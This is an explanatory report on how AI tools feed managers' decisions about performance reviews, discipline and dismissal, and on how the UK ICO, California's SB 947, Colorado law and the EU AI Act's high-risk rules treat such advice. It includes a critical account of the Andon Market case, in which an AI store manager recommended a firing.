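# Regulating AI advice to managers on discipline, dismissal and performance review

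## How AI advice becomes part of a personnel decision

Employers increasingly use AI to help decide which employees to rate poorly, warn or dismiss. The software may score every employee from records of their work, draft a performance review, or answer a manager's question about one person. Often a human manager still makes the final decision. AI advice, in this setting, means any AI output (a score, flag, draft, answer or recommendation) that a human manager considers before deciding about a worker. An automated decision takes effect with no meaningful human involvement. The European Union, the United Kingdom, California and Colorado all have rules on AI or automated decisions that apply to the workplace, but each draws the line between regulated and unregulated use differently.

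### From workplace data to a decision

AI advice on a personnel decision starts with a record of work. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about algorithmic management, its term for technology that fully or partly automates managers' tasks. Of the 15 uses the survey covered, some collect data on hours, speed of work, location, and the tone of calls and emails. Others evaluate workers by setting targets, keeping leaderboards, rewarding good work or sanctioning poor work. Not all of these uses involve AI. For example, a clocking-in system can count late arrivals without it, and a manager can check the count against the shift schedule.

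Other tools turn the records into a judgment about a person. *SB 947* (2026), an analysis by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes software that ranks workers, predicts their behavior or directs their tasks. One product, Centrical, collects real-time data on task completion, accuracy, training and sales, and produces rankings and dashboards for managers. Another, WorkTime, monitors office workers' computer activity and ranks them by productivity and distraction. Ranking tools often also generate alerts or suggest an intervention. Much of this is legally known as profiling, the automated processing of personal data to evaluate a person. *What is ADM?* (2026), published by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), quotes the UK's statutory definition, which lists performance at work as its first example.

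Mistakes made at this stage can be hard to detect later. The committee describes a company that put AI cameras in its delivery vans to assess safe driving. The system penalized drivers when other cars cut them off, and some lost bonuses as a result. A manager who saw only the score would not have known that another car had cut the driver off.

When a manager uses a general-purpose chatbot, an AI assistant not sold specifically for personnel decisions, the manager collects the information it works from. A manager who uploads three complaints about an employee and leaves out two good reviews will get advice based only on the complaints. The model's own bias can also affect the decision. *BiasLab* (2026), a study of bias in language models, describes human resources (HR) staff asking such models whether a given hiring consideration is sound. The model's leaning on that question becomes an input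 to the human decision.

How much an AI tool's output can influence a decision depends partly on where it enters the process. *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment* (2026) compares three arrangements in high-volume recruitment. In the lightest, the tool acts as a soft pre-screening filter and its output has no influence on later decisions. This limits the harm from automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. In the middle arrangement, a tool and a human assess the same candidate side by side. This provides more information but leaves it unclear how the two assessments combine. In the heaviest, the tool replaces interviews and draws up the shortlist, leaving the recruiter little to decide. The equivalents in performance management are a score that prompts a conversation, a score considered alongside the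 manager's rating, and a list of names for dismissal.

The timing of the AI's advice also matters. *Humanwashing* (2026), a paper on the design of human oversight, discusses whether the machine's suggestion comes before or after the human's contribution, and whether it comes only on request. A manager who opens the tool before rating an employee may never form a separate view to compare with its output.

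### How a review becomes evidence

A performance review written with AI help can later become evidence for dismissing the employee. In Britain, an employer that dismisses someone for poor performance must have evidence of it. Acas, the public body behind the British code of practice on disciplinary procedures, gives examples in *Dismissals for capability or conduct*, including records of regular, fair reviews that show consistent problems, improvement plans that show a failure to improve, and complaints from colleagues or customers.

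Performance ratings are even more closely tied to dismissal for US federal employees. Under Title 5 of the U.S. Code, an agency removing an employee for unacceptable performance must give written notice of the specific instances it relies on and the "critical elements" of the job that each one concerns. The instances must come from the year before the notice. The Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), which hears appeals against such removals, explains that an "unacceptable" rating on a single critical element can be enough if the agency has followed the required steps. If an AI tool proposed that rating in the spring, its advice is part of the case for dismissal in the fall, even though nobody asked an AI about dismissal.

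Employers can also use performance reviews to support other AI outputs. California's governor approved SB 947, a law on AI in discipline and dismissal, on September 30, 2026 (GovBuddy, *SB 947*, 2026). In some cases, the law requires a person to corroborate an AI output by checking it against data or other evidence before the employer acts on it. Shortly before the bill became law, the law firm CDF Labor Law (2026) listed supervisors' evaluations, personnel files, work product, peer reviews and witness interviews among the materials for that check. An evaluation works well for this purpose if it is independent, but if the manager copied the rating from the dashboard that produced the AI output, the check compares the output with itself.

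### When advice is really an automated decision

Employers do not reliably recognise when they are making automated decisions. During 2025 the ICO contacted 37 employers that it thought likely to use automated recruitment tools. Most considered it unlikely that the rules on automated decisions applied to them, but the ICO concluded that 16 were probably making such decisions (*Introduction* to its findings).

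Employers told the ICO that hiring managers reviewed candidates' scores on a dashboard and selected candidates by hand. But the evidence often suggested that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of candidates near the bottom. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* illustrates this with a tool that labels candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone, but in practice concentrates on the greens and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as automated decisions, even though a person clicked the button each time. Green candidates in the same batch may get real consideration, so the same tool can provide advice about some candidates and make automated decisions about others.

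The ICO chose employers that it already suspected of using the tools, so the figure of 16 out of 37 is not an estimate for employers in general. *Recruitment rewired* describes the exercise as voluntary engagement, not an audit. In a dismissal, unlike in recruitment, the manager usually knows the person and has information besides the score, which should help. That advantage shrinks when the person confirming the dismissal works in a central HR office and has never met the worker.

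By contrast, the ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), gives an example of a decision with meaningful human involvement. A clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late a set number of times, and an HR manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The ICO considers the human involvement meaningful even though the warning is based on the system's data. The manager reviewed the evidence before issuing the warning and could have decided against it. From here on, "human review" means that a person examines an AI output before the decision takes effect and has the power to reject it.

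A vendor's description of a tool is a poor guide to how employers use it. The ICO found employers making decisions with suitability scores that many providers had not designed or marketed for that purpose.

### What a signature leaves out

A manager's signature on a dismissal letter shows that someone with authority approved it, but not how the AI's advice affected the decision. The manager may have reached the same conclusion before seeing the advice, changed course because of it, or signed without ever forming a view.

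Researchers who study reliance on AI have had to deal with this problem, and their methods show what a personnel file would need to contain. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes two common measures. The switch fraction is how often people drop their initial answer for the AI's. The weight of advice is how far they move toward it, usually calculated as:

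weight of advice = (final judgment − initial judgment) ÷ (AI advice − initial judgment)

Suppose a manager would have rated an employee 4 out of 5, the software suggests 2, and the manager enters 3. The weight of advice is (3 − 4) ÷ (2 − 4), or 0.5. It would be 1 if the manager had entered 2, and 0 if the manager had stayed at 4. Calculating it requires the manager's initial rating, but a signed review shows only the final one.

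A record of the manager's initial judgment does not always show whether the manager relied on the AI. If the manager would have given the 2 that the AI recommended anyway, the formula's denominator is zero and it gives no answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for decisions between two options. When the person's first decision matches the AI's advice, nobody can infer reliance, because the person may have relied on the AI or simply agreed with it.

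Approval rates are weak evidence too. A manager who confirms all 100 dismissals that a tool flags may have a very accurate tool, or may have stopped reading its output carefully. Better evidence would be a note of the manager's view written before the output appeared, a log of which documents the manager opened, and reasons that cite facts other than the score. The ICO's draft guidance tells organizations to keep a record of how the human took part. Managers seem aware of the problem. In the OECD survey, users of these tools most often reported concern about unclear accountability when a decision turns out wrong (28%).

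### Four invented cases

The four cases below are invented and simpler than real arrangements, which can mix their features. *An AI Store Manager Helped Fire a Human Worker* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes one such arrangement, in which an AI "store manager" recommended firing a worker for repeated lateness.

In Case A, an invented example, a manager asks a chatbot about company policy and the law on a problem such as lateness, without giving facts about any person. The chatbot evaluates nobody, and the exchange resembles looking something up in a handbook. But if the chatbot wrongly answers that three late arrivals justify dismissal, the manager may dismiss someone on that basis a week later.

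In Case B, which is invented, a manager writes and rates a review, and AI then edits the wording. The manager's rating stays the same, but wording has effects too. *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (Nguyen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared emails about awkward workplace situations, more than 600 in all, written by language models and by people playing an HR officer. The models wrote more formally and with more empathy. People passed 23.5% of the scenarios and models 48% to 54%, while human drafts rewritten by a model could beat both. The grader was itself a language model, so the scores are a poor guide to how an employee or a judge would react. For a review, the bigger worry is that the AI changes the meaning unnoticed while editing the wording, for example by turning "missed two deadlines in March" into "repeatedly misses deadlines."

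In Case C, which is invented, a manager uploads an employee's file, asks a chatbot whether to warn or dismiss the employee, and follows its recommendation to dismiss. The AI assesses facts about a particular person and proposes an outcome, which the manager is free to reject. The recommendation may have led to the dismissal if the manager had been leaning toward a warning, but it provided little more than reassurance if the manager had already decided to dismiss.

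In Case D, an invented example, HR software scores all staff and flags the lowest 5%, and a manager confirms each dismissal. In a company of 2,000 people, the software flags 100 however well everyone works, because the cut-off is relative. It also determines whose dismissal the manager considers. "Confirms" could mean spending an hour on each file or clicking through all 100 in a morning. The description deliberately leaves this open because under some laws it changes the result.

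### The legal triggers

Whether a law covers any of these cases depends on its trigger, the fact that brings a use of AI within its scope. Some terms vary by place. The EU's AI Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it at work. In the four cases, the employer is the deployer. California calls software whose output assists or replaces human judgment an automated decision system (ADS), though the definition differs somewhat between its laws. Colorado's 2026 law and California's privacy regulations instead use the term automated decision-making technology (ADMT). In Colorado, ADMT covers technology whose output is used to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about an individual, according to the Colorado General Assembly's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*.

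There are five kinds of trigger, and a single dismissal can meet more than one:

- Purpose: under the EU AI Act, whether a system is high-risk (allowed, but subject to strict duties) depends chiefly on its intended purpose, the use for which the provider designs and presents it.
- Human involvement: the UK's rules on automated decisions, like the EU rules they grew out of, apply to significant decisions in which no person took a meaningful part.
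- Reliance: California's SB 947 turns on how heavily the employer relies on an ADS output when it disciplines or dismisses someone.
- Influence: Colorado's law covers ADMT that an employer uses to "materially influence" a consequential decision, in the words of the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*.
- Liability whatever the AI's role: under general employment and discrimination law, an employer can be liable for an unlawful dismissal whether the idea came from software, a manager or both.

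## Where managers already use AI for reviews, discipline and dismissal

Real workplaces rarely match Cases A to D exactly. The OECD has measured how many firms have software that monitors or rates staff, but there is far less evidence about what managers do with the output when they discipline or dismiss someone. Many of the best-known stories also come from a party with a stake in them, such as a startup testing its own product or a union sponsoring a bill.

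### Systems that monitor and score staff

The labor group Coworker.org has built a database of more than 550 workforce-management products, according to an analysis of SB 947 by California's Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment (2026). Some products do more than count output. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gives the example of Perceptryx, which uses employee surveys and HR data to predict engagement, the risk that people will leave, and how open they are to joining a union. It flags groups and locations so that the employer can respond. The committee describes the product but names no employer that used the predictions against anyone.

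Amazon's warehouses are the usual example of a software score leading to a sanction. Scanners record how fast each worker handles goods, and the software compares the rate with a target. In 2019 The Verge reported on a letter from an Amazon lawyer to US labor regulators. According to the letter, the system generated warnings and terminations for low productivity without input from supervisors, and one Baltimore warehouse had dismissed about 300 workers for inefficiency in roughly a year. Amazon responded that supervisors could override the system. A company's own lawyer is a good source on how its software worked, but the letter describes one site before 2019, and comparing scan rates with a target doesn't require AI. The power to override also doesn't show how much supervisors reviewed the system's decisions. If they seldom used it, the arrangement was Case D with hardly any review.

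In 2026, the California Federation of Labor Unions, which sponsored SB 947, told the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment that Amazon warehouses had used algorithms to impose speed quotas, and that workers skipped bathroom breaks and bypassed safety measures to meet them. The committee printed this allegation among the arguments in support of the bill but made no finding on it.

The same analysis includes an example from the bill's author about an Uber Eats driver. The company suspended the driver after a facial recognition check, and the driver brought a discrimination claim. The author calls the technology "ethnically-biased," but the parties settled, so the case produced no ruling on whether it was. (Courts did rule on the Uber and Ola drivers' complaints in the Netherlands, under the European rules discussed later.)

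### The developer locked out by his employer's system

Another example from the same source is a California software developer whose employer's system "terminated him due to an error in the system's data." It locked him out of the office and his workstation, all without human intervention, and he missed three weeks of work without pay before the company resolved the problem.

In 2018, the story of a developer named Ibrahim Diallo made the news. According to an article in The Conversation, a previous manager had not renewed his contract on a new computer system. Other automated systems then acted on the lapsed contract, so his security pass stopped working and his login failed. Eventually, security staff walked him out of the building. His managers could not explain the process or stop it.

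The systems at Diallo's company followed a fixed sequence that started with a human omission, and no AI was involved. The Conversation points out that they had no model of personnel rules and had learned nothing from data. They probably would not even count as an automated decision system under the definition in the committee's analysis, which requires a process derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI. The process must also issue a simplified output, such as a score or recommendation, that assists or replaces human discretion, and nobody at the company was exercising discretion about whether to keep Diallo.

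The article suggested that AI might have prevented the mistake, because a system able to interpret the personnel handbook could have detected that something was wrong. That is speculation, but it fits the facts better than the bill's use of the story. Diallo had no manager with the power to overrule the computer, and an employer can leave its managers without that power whether or not the computer runs AI.

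### Tools that draft and summarize reviews

Drafting tools use a manager's notes, an employee's goals and colleagues' feedback to produce text for the manager to edit, much as in Case B. Some large employers use them openly. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that JPMorgan Chase was letting staff use its in-house language model to help write year-end reviews, and Boston Consulting Group has described a similar internal tool. These accounts show that staff are allowed to use the tools, but not whether the drafts changed anyone's rating.

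Managers' answers suggest that they use AI for more than wording. In a June 2025 poll by the résumé website Resume Builder, 91% of the managers who used AI to manage their teams said they used it to assess performance, and 88% to draft performance improvement plans. The poll is weak evidence, for reasons given below, but the second figure matters because an improvement plan sets the targets an employee must meet to keep the job. If an AI tool proposes targets that nobody could reach in six weeks and the manager leaves them in, the employee's failure to meet them becomes evidence for dismissal.

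NBC News reported, citing unnamed sources, that the US government planned to have a language model read federal employees' accounts of their work and assess whether each person's work was essential. The accounts were replies to a February 2025 email in which the Office of Personnel Management asked each employee for about five bullet points on what they had done the previous week. Elon Musk, then leading the administration's cost-cutting drive, posted that a failure to reply would count as a resignation.

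That report is evidence only that people with knowledge of the project expected an AI system to make these assessments, not that anyone lost a job because of the system's output. Five bullet points about a week's work are also weak evidence of whether a job is essential, and they contain none of the specific failures that an agency must cite when it removes someone for unacceptable performance under Title 5.

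### Chatbots that managers consult

When a manager asks a chatbot whether to dismiss someone, the exchange usually stays in the manager's account, and outsiders learn of it only if the manager mentions it or a dispute reveals it. Surveys give a rough idea of which tools managers use. Among the AI-using managers in Resume Builder's poll, 53% relied most on ChatGPT, 29% on Microsoft's Copilot, 16% on Google's Gemini and 3% on something else. Specialized HR software may still be common as a secondary tool, but the answers suggest that Case C is more typical than Case D.

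The law firm Proskauer read the poll as a sign that managers' use of AI in personnel decisions "may be more extensive than their employers realize." Yet most of the managers said their company encouraged them to use AI in managing people. Both could be true if companies promote AI in general but never ask what managers do with it. Of the managers using AI to manage their teams, only 32% had received formal training in using it ethically, while 43% had received informal guidance and 24% had received neither.

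### The San Francisco shop

The most widely reported dismissal involving AI took place in the summer of 2026 at Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents, had opened the shop in April with an agent called Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude, as its manager. The startup gave Luna a company credit card, internet access and a budget of $100,000, according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). Luna chose the stock, hired the staff and ran the shop through security cameras, email and a phone line. But Andon Labs is the workers' legal employer and guarantees their pay, Fortune (2026) reported.

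Luna, an AI store manager, had written an employee handbook under which three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would bring a formal written warning and repeated lateness could lead to termination. One employee then arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. By that time the handbook was no longer in Luna's memory, and Luna kept excusing the lateness. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) recounts that the employee also made a snack run on the company card after Luna had withdrawn its approval. Another time, Luna told the employee to stay because the shop would otherwise have been unattended.

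Andon Labs staff eventually stepped in and told Luna to search its memory for the guidelines and to "think about if this [employee] is really the right fit." Luna first recommended a formal warning, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*. A staff member told it that the employee had already received warnings, and Luna agreed to dismissal after further prompting. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that people at the lab reviewed that recommendation and carried it out.

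The accounts conflict on several details:

- Earlier warnings: The Next Web has Luna issuing progressive warnings and arranging extra training for months, while The Star describes a lenient manager that routinely forgave the lateness.
- Who told the employee: Barmann writes that Luna informed the employee and the other staff. Pirate Wires (2026) reports that Luna did not carry out the dismissal and thought it best done in a conversation, by a person.
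- The model: The Star names Claude Opus 4.8 and The Next Web names Claude Sonnet 4.6. By December the shop was running on Claude Fable 5.2, as a photograph in KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* shows.

The conflict over warnings matters most for judging the dismissal. If the employee had received several warnings, the dismissal followed the handbook. If the warnings were vague or Luna had in effect tolerated the lateness, Luna went from forgiving the employee to dismissing them because somebody at the lab reminded Luna of a rule.

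Most coverage credited the AI with the decision. Perrigo (2026), in *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*, presented the case in Time as an early glimpse of having an AI boss. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database, *AI Manager Fires Human Employee in San Francisco Store* (2026), also claims in its headline that the firing led "to financial losses." The OECD warns that such entries do not represent its official views. The shop has not made a profit, but the more detailed accounts do not connect that to the dismissal, and Andon Labs says it never expected a profit, according to The Next Web.

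On the reported facts, this was AI advice, because people reviewed it and could reject it. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, said the lab would have intervened if it had thought the decision illegal or unethical. But the advice was hardly independent. The reviewers had also chosen the moment, pointed Luna to the policy, told it about earlier warnings and asked a question that favoured dismissal. When Luna proposed a warning, they prompted it again. A manager in Case C can do the same with any chatbot, and the recommendation in the file may be little more than the manager's own opinion, made to sound more impartial.

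Most of what the public knows about the case comes from a blog post by Andon Labs, which benefits from the attention. Barmann calls the shop a marketing tool. Pirate Wires did some independent checking by visiting the shop, where a co-worker confirmed the dismissal, described the former colleague as unreliable, and called Luna "a damn near non-entity" as a supervisor. The co-worker's account supports the claim that the dismissal happened, but not the details of what Luna recommended and when.

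Andon Labs also replayed the scenario with other models and concluded that the most advanced ones would have reached the same verdict, while weaker ones would have been more hesitant. Because the lab's staff had shaped the scenario, the replay is better evidence of how models respond to a well-documented case and a pointed question than of how they would manage staff if left alone. When left alone, Luna was too lenient, and Petersson thought a human manager would have acted much sooner. After the dismissal, Luna was too hasty, quickly recommending a replacement who may have lacked the qualifications and had missed the first scheduled interview.

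The case soon entered the debate over SB 947. "Nobody wants to be fired by a machine," said state senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, in a news report about the shop that his office reposted, *AI fired an S.F. store employee. Will California crack down on 'robobosses'?*. McNerney wanted people to look at the record before a worker is fired. People at Andon Market had done that, so the case better illustrates how people can steer an AI's advice than how a dismissal can happen without human review.

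### How common these uses are

The best figures come from the OECD's 2024 telephone survey of 6,047 mid-level managers at firms with 20 or more employees (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025). The OECD sampled by firm size and sector and weighted the results to make them representative. It grouped the 15 uses into instructing, monitoring and evaluating workers.

| Share of managers whose firm has at least one tool to... | instruct | monitor | evaluate |
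|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| France, Germany, Italy and Spain (average) | 69% | 67% | 35% |
| Japan | 25% | 32% | 11% |

Tools to "sanction poor work performance," the use closest to discipline, were much rarer. Across all six countries, 14% of managers reported one, compared with 23% for tools that reward good performance. The share reporting AI tools for discipline could be at most 14%, and only as far as managers knew of the tools, because the OECD counted software of any kind. The OECD also warns that its broad definition accounts for the high overall totals. A firm that has such a tool may seldom act on it.

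TUAC (2025), which represents trade unions at the OECD, called the adoption rates alarming and highlighted that 55% of US firms monitor workers' conversations. The same data also offer some reassurance, since 60% of managers said the tools improved their decisions. But nearly two-thirds of managers using them had at least one concern, and 27% reported trouble following the logic of the output. Managers who cannot follow the logic are badly placed to review a low score because they cannot see the reasons for it.

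SB 947's author cited a 2024 US survey in which 40% of workers reported experiencing some form of automated task management. The share was 63% among Black workers, 52% among Latino workers and 35% among white workers. Task management covers much more than discipline, so these figures do not show which workers are more likely to lose a job because of a score.

### The Resume Builder poll

A less careful survey has had more political influence. Resume Builder commissioned an online poll of 1,342 US managers, launched on June 24, 2025. It reported that 6 in 10 relied on AI for decisions about the people they managed, and that more than 1 in 5 frequently let AI make final decisions without human input. Axios had covered the poll by July 2 in *Managers let AI assess raises, promotions, even layoffs, survey finds* (2025).

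Those two headline figures are percentages of different groups. About 65% of the managers polled used AI at work, and 94% of those used it for decisions about staff, which is 61% of the whole sample. The "1 in 5" is a share of that 61%. Within this group, 5% said they let AI decide without human input all the time and 16% said they did so often, which together is about 13% of everyone polled. Another 24% of the group did so sometimes. For terminations, 64% of the group used AI in some way, or about 39% of the whole sample.

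A bigger problem is that Resume Builder's write-up does not reproduce the questions, so readers cannot tell what managers understood by using AI to "determine" a raise or a termination. It could mean following a recommendation or asking ChatGPT to edit a dismissal letter. Even the 6 in 10 figure is hard to interpret, because the most common use among these managers was creating training materials (97%). Some of the answers are also hard to reconcile. Many managers said that AI decided without human input at least sometimes, yet nearly all were willing to step in if they disagreed with a recommendation, and reading a recommendation closely enough to disagree with it is a form of human input.

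The sample is also a weakness. Pollfish, an online polling platform, ran the survey, and there is no mention of random sampling or weighting in the methodology note. Managers needed a household income of at least $75,000 and at least an associate degree to qualify, which probably excluded many supervisors in shops and warehouses. The company behind the poll runs a résumé website and gains from headlines about insecure jobs. The survey's figures do not support one of those headlines, that 1 in 4 managers had replaced their direct reports with AI. Of the managers using AI on their teams, 46% had been asked to assess whether AI could replace a position. Of those, 57% concluded that it could, and 43% made the replacement. If the 43% is a share of the 57%, about 1 in 4 of the managers asked to make the assessment replaced a position, or roughly 7% of the whole sample.

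Proskauer introduced the results with "If a recent survey is to be believed," but the unions behind SB 947 presented them with less caution. In a statement printed by the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment in June 2026, the California Federation of Labor Unions said that 60% of managers use AI for "critical decisions about workers," and that 20% of those managers let it make final decisions without any human input or oversight. The federation applied each percentage to the right group, but it dropped the word "often" and described a figure that includes training materials as one about critical decisions. It also called the poll a survey of employers, although the respondents were individual managers, who may not have known their company's policy.

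In July 2026, the same platform surveyed managers at larger US companies about layoffs and dismissals, but included only those who already used AI to help make decisions about their staff. The survey can therefore show what these managers do with AI, but not how many managers use it this way. A more useful survey would ask a random sample of managers whether they consulted an AI tool about the last person they dismissed, what it recommended, and whether they had already made up their minds.

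## The EU AI Act: coverage by the system's purpose

Whether an AI tool counts as high-risk under the EU's 2024 AI Act depends mainly on its intended purpose. It therefore makes little difference whether a manager had decided before consulting the tool, and its class is the same whether the manager follows its recommendation blindly or ignores it.

To classify a tool, the provider first checks whether the tool's intended purpose matches a use listed in Annex III of the Act. If it does, the tool is high-risk unless it qualifies for the Article 6(3) exemption (the filter), which covers listed systems that do not materially influence a decision. A tool that profiles people never qualifies for the filter.

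The fullest explanation of this test is in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), invited comments until 23 June. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a software vendor's blog post, the Commission later extended the deadline to 23 July and promised final guidelines by the end of the year. In early December the Commission's page for the guidelines still had only the draft, so the paragraph numbers and examples may change.

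Even the final version will not be binding. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but expects national regulators to follow the Commission's approach.

### What point 4(b) lists

Annex III has two points on employment. Point 4(a) deals with recruitment and point 4(b) with what happens after hiring. Under point 4(b), an AI system is on the list if its provider intends it for any of these uses:

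- making decisions that affect the terms of a working relationship, promotion or termination
- allocating tasks based on a person's behavior, traits or characteristics
- monitoring and evaluating people's performance and behavior at work

The European Commission reads "termination" broadly. It includes dismissal, redundancy and an AI-driven decision not to renew a fixed-term contract, and it extends to self-employed people who work through platforms. The Commission gives the example of an online tutoring platform that calculates a performance score for each tutor. If the score stays below 4 out of 5 for three weeks, the system suspends the tutor's account for a month, and if low ratings persist, it closes the account permanently. The Commission treats the closure as a termination, even without a dismissal letter, because the tutor can no longer accept lessons.

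Task allocation can also work like a sanction. Another of the Commission's examples is a scheduling system that ranks workers partly on punctuality and missed shifts, then gives lower-ranked workers less important shifts, lower variable pay and possibly less work. A worker with a poor record loses money even though no manager has disciplined them. The Commission considers this system high-risk.

Discipline itself is not on the Act's list, but it usually falls under monitoring and evaluation, because the European Commission counts punctuality and adherence to workplace rules as "behaviour." The Commission also treats monitoring and evaluation as a separate category, which applies whether or not the evaluation affects pay, hours or any other term of the contract. A tool that uses an employee's lateness record to suggest a warning is therefore on the list, even if the warning changes nothing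 in the contract.

The provision on decisions covers discipline less reliably. It applies to fundamental terms of the working relationship, such as pay, working time and leave, and the Commission says a change must have some significance, so moving someone's desk or shifting their lunch break within a shift does not count. An unpaid suspension or a demotion would clearly qualify. A first written warning might not, even though it can lead to dismissal later, and the Commission gives no example of one.

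That could leave a small gap. Suppose a manager establishes that an employee was late three times without an excuse and enters only that number, and a tool returns the sanction in the company's policy. The tool has hardly evaluated the employee, so it may fall outside point 4(b) if the sanction is a warning. If the tool also proposes suspensions and dismissals, the part of point 4(b) on decisions would probably cover it.

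The Commission also leaves out systems that employers deploy purely for safety, to protect property or to meet outside legal obligations, such as logging transactions under financial market rules. Such systems often produce the evidence used in discipline. If a shop installs AI cameras against theft and HR later uses their alerts to assess staff, the shop is no longer using the cameras purely to protect property. The Commission bases this exclusion on how the employer deploys the system, while the rest of the test depends on what the provider intended, and it does not explain how to combine the two.

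Whether a system is high-risk can also depend on who receives its alerts. According to the Commission, a system that warns a clerk who is about to send a document to the wrong person is not high-risk if only the clerk sees the warning and the system is not designed to push for more output. The Commission does not give that assurance if the clerk's manager also receives the warning.

Some monitoring is illegal whatever safeguards the employer adds. Article 5 of the Act bans AI that infers workers' emotions from biometric data, such as the face or voice, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission does not regard typed text as biometric data. The ban therefore covers software that infers a call-center worker's mood from their voice, but not software that rates the tone of their emails, which may instead fall on the Act's high-risk list.

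### Why a human decision-maker does not change the class

Many vendors describe their products as decision support and stress that a person always decides. Under paragraph 70 of the draft, the person's role has no effect on whether a system is on the list, which depends only on whether the system's intended purpose includes a listed use. The European Commission reasons that the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so oversight cannot also exempt a system from the category. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, likewise tells employers that a tool that materially influences employment decisions may be high-risk even if a person makes the final decision.

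The Commission applies this to a recruitment tool that sorts candidates into a "top 5" or labels them as a high or low fit. Recruiters can review and override the results. The tool is still high-risk because its rankings are a primary input to the decision.

One part of point 4(b) seems to make human involvement relevant. It covers systems intended "to make decisions," and paragraph 258 extends this to cases in which a person formally decides but "significantly relies" on the output. A provider could point to instructions that describe its dismissal tool as only one minor input out of ten, and argue that nobody is supposed to rely on it significantly. This might take the tool outside the part on decisions, but it would not help if the tool assesses the employee's work or conduct, because the part on evaluation does not mention decisions.

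The provider has to settle the class before it puts the tool on the market or into service, so a tool can be high-risk before any manager has opened it. The Act defines intended purpose by what the provider states in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A vendor whose website promises to "find your weakest performers" would struggle to rely on a line in the contract saying that scores are for information only. An employer that builds its own tool and puts it into service under its own name is the provider as well as the deployer, and has to do the classification itself. (General-purpose chatbots are harder to place and come later.)

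The Commission assesses the modules of a product together when their joint output materially influences a decision about someone, so splitting a product into parts does not in itself avoid coverage. For example, one module might collect attendance data, another summarize complaints and a third suggest a sanction. The same rule applies to AI agents that perform a series of linked actions. A module can still be exempt if it is genuinely separable and does not feed the recommendation.

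### The four conditions of the filter

A listed system escapes the high-risk class if it meets any one of four conditions in Article 6(3):

- Narrow procedural task: The system converts documents into text, sorts them into fixed categories or finds duplicates. Scoring or ranking the material goes beyond this.
- Improving finished human work: A person has completed the task and reached a result, and the system refines it without producing a materially different one.
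- Detecting patterns in decisions: The system compares completed human assessments with earlier ones and points out deviations. It must not replace or influence an assessment without proper human review.
- Preparatory task: The system indexes, searches or links material before the assessment begins.

The European Commission wants these conditions read narrowly because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. It also regards the list as complete, so a provider cannot argue that a system is harmless even though it meets none of the four.

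Providers assess for themselves whether their systems are exempt. They must document the assessment and register each exempt system in a public EU database, where employers can check it before buying. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register.

The European Commission illustrates the filter with two tools for managers. One collects monthly attendance records from a manufacturer's timekeeping application and arranges them into reports and dashboards. Its task is preparatory because the employees entered the data themselves and the system does not score or flag anyone or make recommendations. The other, a writing assistant at a consultancy, counts as improving finished human work. Managers first finish their promotion reports, including the ratings and the reasons for them. The assistant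 then makes the language clearer, matches it to company style and flags possibly biased wording, and the managers check the result.

A system that alerts a manager that a fixed-term contract is about to expire can also be exempt. The European Commission reasons that the contract ends by its own terms and not because of the system. The alert must not involve any judgment of the employee or suggest what to do. The Commission's reasoning no longer applies if the message adds that the employee's sales are below average or recommends against renewal.

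Performance scoring, by contrast, counts as high-risk. The Commission's examples include a system that rates workers on deliveries per hour, and one at a law firm that combines associates' billing hours, turnaround times and responsiveness to emails into a score used to allocate work. Both systems evaluate a person's work, whereas with the attendance report the manager does the evaluating.

Paragraph 108 is the most important passage for AI advice. A system whose output is meant to inform a person's assessment can count as preparatory only if it provides general input. The Commission's example is a tool that shows an official the relevant legal provisions and internal guidelines without analyzing the case. A system that produces a specific recommendation or evaluation of the case "plays a decisive role" and cannot count as preparatory. Telling a manager that the policy allows dismissal after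 two written warnings is general input, but advising that a particular employee be dismissed is a recommendation.

Summaries are harder to classify. A dated list of the documents in an employee's file looks preparatory. A summary that opens with "a persistent pattern of poor performance" evaluates the employee, even if it recommends nothing. Many summaries will fall in between, because choosing which complaints to mention shapes the manager's view. The draft has no example of a tool that summarizes personnel files.

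### Profiling defeats the filter

Even a system that meets one of the four conditions is high-risk if it profiles people. The AI Act uses the definition of profiling in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the European Commission counts evaluations of a person's performance at work, reliability or behavior as profiling. Sorting employees by age or height isn't necessarily profiling, because it need not involve a judgment or prediction.

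This rule removes most of the remaining doubt about tools that assess employees. A vendor's claim that a "performance insight" is only preparatory makes no difference if the system produced it by evaluating a named employee's data. The rule doesn't affect the attendance report, which repeats the records without judging anyone. In employment, the filter is therefore useful mainly for tools that handle documents and wording, and rarely for tools that assess people.

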